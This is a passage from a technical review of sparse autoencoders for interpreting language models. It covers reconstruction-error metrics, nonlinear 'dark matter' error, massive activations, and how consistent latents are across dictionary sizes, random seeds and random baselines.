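Ablation here usually means setting the layer's activations to zero. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of figures for one Gemma Scope SAE, lists a loss of 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the SAE and 12.44 with ablation. The score is therefore 1 − 0.11/9.50, or 98.8 percent, although the SAE explains only 75 percent of the variance.

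The score is high partly because the denominator is large. A loss of 12.44 is about what Gemma would get by giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and almost any reconstruction looks good compared with that.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objected that such percentages make severe damage look minor. The same reduction in loss takes more training when the loss is already low. Going from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, takes far more than going from 5.0 to 4.5. Bushnaq suggested instead estimating how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as badly as the one with the SAE inserted.

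Gemma's loss is 2.94. If loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, then a model with loss L matches one trained with (2.94/L)²⁰ times Gemma's compute.

| Loss recovered | Loss with SAE | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 3.05 | 48% |
| 95% | 3.42 | 5% |
| 90% | 3.89 | 0.4% |

So even a drop from 98.8 to 90 percent would mean losing almost all of the training. This result depends heavily on the exponent, which is an assumption. If the exponent were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the figure in the first row would fall from 48 to 29 percent.

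*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) recounts the best-known figure of this kind, which is that GPT-4 with a TopK SAE inserted has the same loss as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most SAEs would score between 1 and 10 percent. These estimates are for one SAE at one layer, but studying how latents interact across layers requires inserting several at once.

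Leo Gao, first author of the GPT-4 study, largely agreed and said that comparing with zeroed activations gives misleadingly large numbers. But he wanted to measure how well people can explain when a latent fires, in addition to reconstruction. Neel Nanda also accepted the point, but noted that the right scaling curve is usually hard to find, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute. That seems right for discovering concepts a researcher had not thought of, but it is much less reassuring for showing that a model contains nothing dangerous, because the dangerous part could be in the missing 90 percent.

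### Linear and nonlinear error

A larger dictionary reduces the error, but possibly not to zero. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance with the curve

0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is now the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining. If the curve held that far, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still leave 14.6 percent unexplained. Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant 0.09 comes from parts of the activations with no sparse structure, such as Gaussian noise.

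Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this unexplained part directly, using 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

The linear error is Bx, the part of the reconstruction error that a matrix B can predict from the activation x, and the nonlinear error is the remainder r. If the dictionary has no latent for some feature, and that feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error will contain the feature's exact contribution, which a matrix can compute from x. If the encoder activates the wrong latents or activates them at the wrong strength, the error depends on which latents passed their thresholds, and a matrix generally can't reproduce that dependence.

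The matrix B predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, with lower percentages for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but B does more than correct their length. If it only did that, Bx would point almost exactly along x, whereas the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

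On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, the nonlinear error stayed near 12.2 percent of the variance at every dictionary size from 16,000 latents to a million. The total followed the curve 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317), where W is the number of latents. These two fits give the following breakdown:

| Latents | Total variance unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
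| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

All of the improvement comes from the linear part. The larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as the smaller ones. However, in the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, and allowing more active latents reduced it too. The constant 12.2 percent therefore applies only to the middle of the model at a fixed sparsity.

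A poor encoder could produce nonlinear error. To test this, each dictionary was kept fixed and the encoder was replaced with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for good latents, using as many latents per token as before. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part at 11.7 percent. The encoder's failure to find the best latents (the amortisation gap) thus seems to explain little of the nonlinear error. The floor of the fitted curve fell from 18.6 to 13.6 percent, so such floors depend on the encoder as well as on the activations.

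### Evidence that the remainder differs in kind

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE itself introduces, and the linear error mostly of features it hasn't learned yet, plus some dense material. Their first piece of evidence comes from a test of whether a vector looks like a sum of separate features.

Suppose that two perpendicular features have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The possible nonzero activations are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with squared lengths 4, 9 and 13. Their inner products with the fixed vector (2, 3) are also 4, 9 and 13, so a linear formula predicts the squared length of a sum of such on-or-off features. In practice, linear formulas predicted the squared length of the full activations almost perfectly and that of the linear error well, but they were notably less accurate for the nonlinear error.

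The second test was to train new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the SAE for nonlinear error left 59 percent. Latents from the first were also about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. Both differences are small. Because the second SAE explained 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear error, it captured a good deal of sparse structure, so the nonlinear error can't be only featureless noise.

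The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding one part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, whichever part it was.

The method worked well on artificial activations made by adding known amounts of noise to an SAE's own reconstructions. Its estimates of the dense part and the introduced part had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But it failed on sums of random directions, where the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even without any noise. The nonlinear error can therefore be read as the SAE's own mistakes only if the model's real features are arranged much like an SAE's latents.

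### SAE errors and random errors

Any change to an activation disturbs the model's predictions a little, so the damage from an SAE needs a baseline. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced each residual stream activation for two million tokens in GPT-2 small with either its SAE reconstruction or, as the baseline, a random point equally far from the original. Gurnee measured the damage with KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the change. Loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it would miss a change in how the rest are distributed.

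Reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random points did. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so errors that build up across tokens did not cause it. The shortened reconstructions did not cause it either.

One explanation is that random errors are unusually harmless. A random vector in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space typically has a component of only about 1/√768, or one twenty-eighth, of its length along any given direction. If later layers respond to particular directions and filter out small changes, they will remove most random noise but not an SAE error that weakens one real feature. One reader of Gurnee's post took the result as tentative evidence that SAEs find the right directions but get the strengths wrong. Others thought the comparison was unfair because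 real activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested the second idea in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error. This error generally did about as much damage as the SAE's. In layer 6, the two errors did almost equal damage across SAEs with different L0s, but results in other layers varied considerably.

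The original puzzle is therefore mostly solved, but the answer is unfavorable to SAEs. In this experiment, an SAE's errors did about as much damage as an ordinary change of the same size. They should have done less if the SAE kept what the model uses and discarded the rest.

### Massive activations

Explained variance is also a problematic measure because a few enormous values can dominate it. At certain tokens, often including the first, early MLPs write values far larger than those elsewhere in the residual stream. These massive activations cause other tokens to attend to the tokens that carry them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, reports that massive activations can concentrate most of the variance in one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of ten models, PC1 accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance.

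Suppose that the variance adds up to 1,000 units, of which 999 lie along PC1. An SAE that reproduces PC1 exactly and misses a third of the last unit will explain 99.97 percent of the variance, but it has still lost a third of everything else. In general, if PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly,

unexplained share outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

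Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33.0 percent of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). The standard explained-variance score understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

Massive activations also affect what the SAE learns. A single latent pointing along PC1 can reproduce the component in that direction, but so can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), where the first coordinate lies along PC1. When both fire at strength z, their second coordinates cancel and leave (1.2z, 0). TopK training doesn't favour either solution as long as both fit within the limit on active latents. An L1 penalty, which encourages an SAE to break up a circle, favours the single latent here because producing one unit along PC1 takes a total strength of 1 with that latent and 1.67 with the pair.

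Each dictionary had 38 to 106 latents that shared PC1 in this way. Delisle and Tan call them tiles, though they fire together on one direction rather than covering separate stretches of a curve. Their combination differs between training runs. Deleting one badly damages the model's predictions, mainly because the second coordinates of the others no longer cancel. These latents therefore rank among the most important in the dictionary. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random.

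The tiles also take up places among the 64 active latents. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 pointed at least slightly along PC1. Delisle and Tan therefore tried removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the finished reconstruction. This cut the error outside PC1 by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models, so most of that error evidently has some other cause.

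### Scores for public dictionaries

How far the standard score understates a public dictionary's error outside PC1 depends on how its developers prepared the activations. In the same study, the median ratio of error outside PC1 to total error was 98.8 for Qwen-Scope on unfiltered text. But Qwen-Scope's developers had dropped activations with extreme lengths from the training data, and when Delisle and Tan dropped about the most extreme 0.8 percent from the test data, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The standard score therefore reflects Qwen-Scope's error outside PC1 only when the test excludes the kind of activations that were left out of training, and even then a ratio near 1 doesn't show that the error is small.

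For Gemma Scope 2 the median ratio was 2.1, so a dictionary that misses 10 percent of the total variance would miss about 21 percent of the variance outside PC1. McDougall and colleagues had divided all the activations at a layer by one fixed number before training. This helps with tuning, but it doesn't change the relative sizes of different tokens' activations, so massive activations remain just as dominant. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale each token's activation separately. In the only one of these dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested both ways, the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the originals.

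The first Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries had ratios of only 1.02 to 1.05. The dark-matter study used these dictionaries and also left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations probably don't account for its results.

### Curved features, rare features or noise

Whether a feature is straight or curved doesn't determine whether its error is linear or nonlinear. If the dictionary has no latents for the circle of radius 1, the whole circle is missing from the reconstruction. A matrix can read it off the activation perfectly, so all of the error is linear. If 24 latents cover the circle and one fires at a time, only 0.6 percent of its variance is missing. The best matrix can then predict only 0.6 percent of that error, and the other 99.4 percent is nonlinear. (For evenly spaced latents, the two percentages are always equal.) The split depends on whether the SAE has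 covered the feature, and a missing circle produces linear error just as a missing straight feature does.

The squared-length test can't identify curves reliably either. Points on a unit circle centred on zero have squared length 1 when the concept is present, and the squared length is 0 when it is absent. No direction is positive all the way round the circle, so a linear formula can't predict the squared length. The circle would therefore fail the test even if it were an ordinary feature that the SAE had not yet learned. A cone like the one for weekdays would do better on the test because it has a direction for intensity.

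Curvature alone wouldn't produce a permanent error floor, because the error on an evenly tiled circle keeps shrinking towards zero as latents are added. For tiling to keep the nonlinear error constant, a growing dictionary would have to start covering new curves about as fast as it improved on old ones, and nobody has shown that this happens. In the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, common curves could also take up latents that would otherwise represent rare features, which would then add to the linear error.

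Some of the evidence fits the idea that SAEs miss rare features. The linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, as expected if new latents pick up features that smaller dictionaries missed. But an SAE can also miss a feature because it is faint. In a discussion of *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, one commenter suggested that some features might occupy several dimensions and have small lengths. Representing such a feature would take several latents and reduce the error very little, so training would only weakly favor learning it, even if it appeared often.

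The missing part may include a linear feature with a large effect. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B. Adding one fixed direction at the last token of layer 16 switched most outputs to English and raised the overlap with a reference English translation by 29.4 points, compared with 6.7 points one layer earlier. Yet no set of Gemma Scope 2 latents reproduced the effect. The direction might lie partly in the SAE's error or be spread thinly over many latents, but curvature can't explain the failure.

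The error can't all be noise, since restoring either part of it improves the model's predictions. It can also carry information about a particular prompt. The same post on SAE errors reports that in Gemma-2-2B, moving the residual stream errors from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject pushes the model towards the plural verb. Some of the error could still be noise, but no current measurement gives the proportion.

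A small reconstruction error would not establish that the latents are the right ones. In one artificial test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B to test how well the effects of individual latents predict their combined effect. Across three tasks, unexplained variance had little correlation with mistakes about the sign of the combined effect (−0.11 to −0.01).

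## Dictionaries of different sizes and random seeds compared

Researchers can test whether latents are a language model's own units without knowing what those units are. If latents are the model's own units, SAEs trained separately on the same activations should find the same ones, regardless of dictionary size or random seed. In practice, the latents only partly match, and researchers disagree about what the differences mean.

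### How latents change as a dictionary grows

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, become three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Larger dictionaries can also cover things that smaller ones miss entirely. For example, a larger SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations had latents for chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

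Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units breaks down into smaller ones.

Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. The experiments used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing that information, and the latent is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the sum now counts it twice, so the new latent has to replace the latents it resembles.

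Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by decoder direction. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, adding novel latents and swapping the others. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

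### Latents built from other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues think sparsity encourages SAEs to combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, but an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

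To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

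Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives canonical units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. The evidence that SAEs are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that their latents are not atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the unexplained part could include something specific to Einstein. A curved feature could also produce the same result even if no latent combines several concepts. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with 12 evenly spaced latents and another uses 24. Half of the 24 can lie midway between two neighbouring latents of the 12, with a cosine of 0.97 to each. A meta-SAE could then write each of these as a sum of its two neighbours, although no position on the circle is more basic than any other.

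### Agreement between random seeds

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights but, unlike dictionary size, does not affect what the SAE can represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

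Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. The percentage of shared latents fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

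Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well and still learn different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million, even though reconstruction at 50 million was generally very close to the reference. They also proved that such SAEs will converge on the same latents under certain conditions. One condition is that every optimal solution contains the same latents (identifiability), so more data cannot help if several different dictionaries are equally good.

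### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent recurs. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For every latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

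On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 percent.

On average, two of these SAEs match on 75 percent of their latents, compared with 42 percent for Pythia. But the matching rule here ignores encoder directions, the dictionaries are half the size, and the model is different. Requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference.

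Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. Automatically generated descriptions contained the word "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4 percent of unstable latents and 32 percent of stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", whereas a typical stable one responded to the phrase "no longer".

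Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents at random, four unstable ones for every stable one. This more than offset the unstable latents' lower activity, since 4 × 0.18 is 0.72, compared with 0.44 for a stable latent. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and had only a modest effect on the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Most of what an SAE contributes on ordinary text therefore comes from latents that recur. But these results are averages, and a latent that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect them.

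Longer training did not eliminate the unstable latents. About 8 percent remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
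| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The SAE with an L1 penalty was by far the most stable but the least accurate. To get both stability and accuracy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But during that training, some latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

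### Rotation within a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents changed from run to run but lay in largely the same subspace. The subspace that best fit the unstable directions from one SAE fit those from another almost as well.

Suppose that activations lie evenly around a circle and an SAE covers it with 12 evenly spaced latents. Rotating all 12 by ten degrees gives a different dictionary with exactly the same error and sparsity. The loss favours neither, so the starting weights determine which one training finds. If the activations were seven isolated points instead, latents pointing straight at them would fit better than any others and should recur across seeds. We should therefore expect latents to vary between seeds wherever activations fill a subspace that has no preferred axes.

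Bhalla and colleagues explain the instability of SAEs the same way. A curve can have many equally valid tilings, so different seeds can give different latents. In the terminology of the theorem about training data, such a curve is not identifiable.

However, the 0.7 rule cannot detect the rotation of a circle covered by four or more evenly spaced latents. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, and every direction in the circle's plane is within 45° of one of these latents, so every latent has a match however far the circle turns. The rule is more sensitive in higher dimensions. Suppose two SAEs each cover a feature with two opposite latents per axis, and their axes are randomly rotated relative to each other. About 90 percent of latents would still have a match in three dimensions, but only about 29 percent would in eight. Latents that fail the test are therefore more likely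 to come from features with many dimensions, or from features covered by few latents, than from simple circles.

The unstable latents also share a large subspace. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80 percent for the stable latents. The unstable latents' subspace could contain many separate curves, or spelling information with no clear axes, and the analysis does not distinguish between these possibilities.

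Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane is therefore enough to cause instability. But rotation within the plane cannot fully explain such a low rate, because four evenly spaced latents would match every direction in the plane. The learned latents must have left gaps in the plane or pointed partly out of it.

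The stability of SAEs with an L1 penalty also suggests that instability has a cause besides symmetry. Rotating a circle of latents doesn't change the L1 penalty, so symmetry alone would make these SAEs as unstable as TopK ones. TopK training also allows several latents to share one direction in combinations that differ between runs, as happened with massive activations. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that ambiguity within a subspace causes every case of instability.

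### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model can have true units even though SAEs disagree about them. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every representation is a sum of atomic features, or atoms, whose strengths are never negative. At most K of the M atoms are present at once. They also require that no combination of up to 2K atomic directions, even with negative weights, comes close to cancelling out.

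Peng and colleagues prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features on some inputs. The atoms are therefore the only efficient way to describe the representations.

Real SAEs usually have fewer latents than there are atoms. The recovery principle describes what these SAEs should find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. For an SAE with m latents, add up the frequencies of all the atoms beyond the m most common:

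T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

A well-trained SAE with the right sparsity will recover atom i if pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the common atoms. Merging two atoms into one latent might save space, but the SAE would then represent either one poorly when it appears alone. The proof therefore requires that every atom sometimes appears without each of the others, though a separate version covers hierarchies.

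The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 100 times larger is certain to recover only ten times as many. SAEs recovered many more than that in simulations. The theory makes three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the latents that are common in both.
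- A large enough SAE should have latents for both general and specific concepts, so a general latent lost to feature splitting should eventually return.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs on about 90 million texts. The dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 latents, with 32 to 128 active at once.

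In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the Gemini latents and 69.4 percent of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again using a cosine of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their latents. PCA directions, the baseline, usually matched about 1 percent of the time and never more than 15 percent, so similarity between the texts alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

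They tested the third prediction on word beginnings, places and biological species. At every level of these hierarchies, from letters to pairs of letters or from continents to countries, the best single latents were most accurate on average in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. With 512 latents, one latent for "a" fired on 96 percent of words starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24 percent, because a separate latent fired on those words instead. The predicted recovery appeared with 131,072 latents, where the best latent for "a" fired on 95 percent.

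The first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite trend, with absorption rising as dictionary size increased. Sparsity may explain the difference. When Peng and colleagues let their smaller SAEs use 128 latents at once, as the largest ones did, the dip disappeared. Feature splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits the earlier finding that most public SAEs are too sparse.

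### Where the two accounts conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether latents from larger SAEs are made of latents from smaller ones, or the reverse. Leask and colleagues break latents from a large SAE into parts that resemble latents from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues instead describe a latent for "transform" in their 4,096-latent SAE as a mixture of latents from the largest SAE, including ones for the word itself, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. They call such mixtures molecules. Both decompositions can be accurate, because overlapping directions can often be written approximately as sums of one another, so neither proves which set of latents is more basic.

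The theory can account for the findings on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs averaged only 35 to 44 active latents across all sizes. If that is too few, the theory predicts that even large dictionaries will contain mixtures. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a wrong sparsity setting could explain almost any failure unless researchers can determine the right one in advance. The results of the seed experiments fit the theory poorly. If the SAEs in those experiments were too sparse, more active latents should have brought them closer to the atoms and to each other. Instead, the proportion of unstable latents more than doubled as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 80.

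Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in emphasis. When Peng and colleagues changed only the seed of their Gemini SAEs, 91.8 percent of latents matched at a dictionary size of 512, 87.0 percent at 4,096 and 54.5 percent at 32,768. The last figure is close to the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found at the same size with a stricter matching rule. Both groups also find that common latents are more likely to recur. The recovery principle does not cover rare latents, so widespread instability does not contradict it. The seed experiments were designed to test whether one SAE's latents can be treated as a complete list of a model's features, and the instability shows that they cannot.

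The evidence for the theory also comes from embeddings of whole texts, while the other studies used activations for single tokens inside a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions.

All these comparisons depend on how close two latents must be to count as the same. If two latents have a cosine of 0.7 and always fire at the same strength, the squared length of the difference between the vectors they add is 60 percent of the squared length of either vector. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its closest counterpart from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was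 at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the setting, 12 to 70 percent of pairs passed. A rule that predicted most results correctly required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96. If language models behave similarly, the 0.7 rule greatly overstates how often two SAEs find latents with the same effect.

Peng and colleagues also argue that curved features are compatible with atoms. They picked 12 latents related to months in their largest Gemini SAE and ran PCA on the activity of those latents alone for all 366 dates, which formed a ring. Eight latents for colours also reproduced a curved arrangement of colours. In their view, atoms that tend to fire together can produce such shapes even if their directions are unrelated. But overlapping latents that tile a ring would give the same picture, so this result does not favour either explanation.

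The two accounts make different assumptions about the directions. A circle centred on zero needs at least three latents in its plane, and any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The atomic theory rules out such dependence, so its uniqueness result does not cover a feature that the model stores as a circle. It would cover months only if each one had a sufficiently independent direction. Training SAEs on the same model with many seeds could help show which account fits the months, because atomic latents should return to the same places on the ring each time, while tiles could shift. The test would need a cosine similarity cutoff much stricter than 0.7, since neighbouring latents among 12 evenly spaced around a circle already have a similarity of 0.87.

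## Comparisons with random dictionaries and with the model's own neurons

Two SAEs can learn the same latent because almost any method would find it. To see what training a dictionary adds, researchers have compared SAEs with controls that learned little or nothing, and with the model's own neurons, which need no dictionary.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and scored the latents with an automated interpretability test. The latents scored about as well as those from trained transformers.

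A random transformer still gives each token its own starting vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. Any given word is rare in text, so its vector appears in the activations only occasionally, even if the model has learned nothing about the word. An SAE can pick up this sparse pattern, and a latent that fires on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe whether the model is random or trained. A good interpretability score therefore can't show that a latent represents something the model has learned. Trained models may also yield latents for more abstract things, such as errors in code, but the score doesn't rate those latents any higher for being abstract.

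### Partly random dictionaries

The experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keep the trained language model and instead hold part of the SAE at random values. There are three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder directions are random, so chance determines what each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
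- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned a model's features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat all three. The researchers tested this mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then used the description to tell texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. For sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one latent or a few. For causal editing, they replaced the values of some latents on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

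The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline did this well on everything. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
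|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a baseline in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the nonsignificant comparisons.

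### What the baselines can and cannot do

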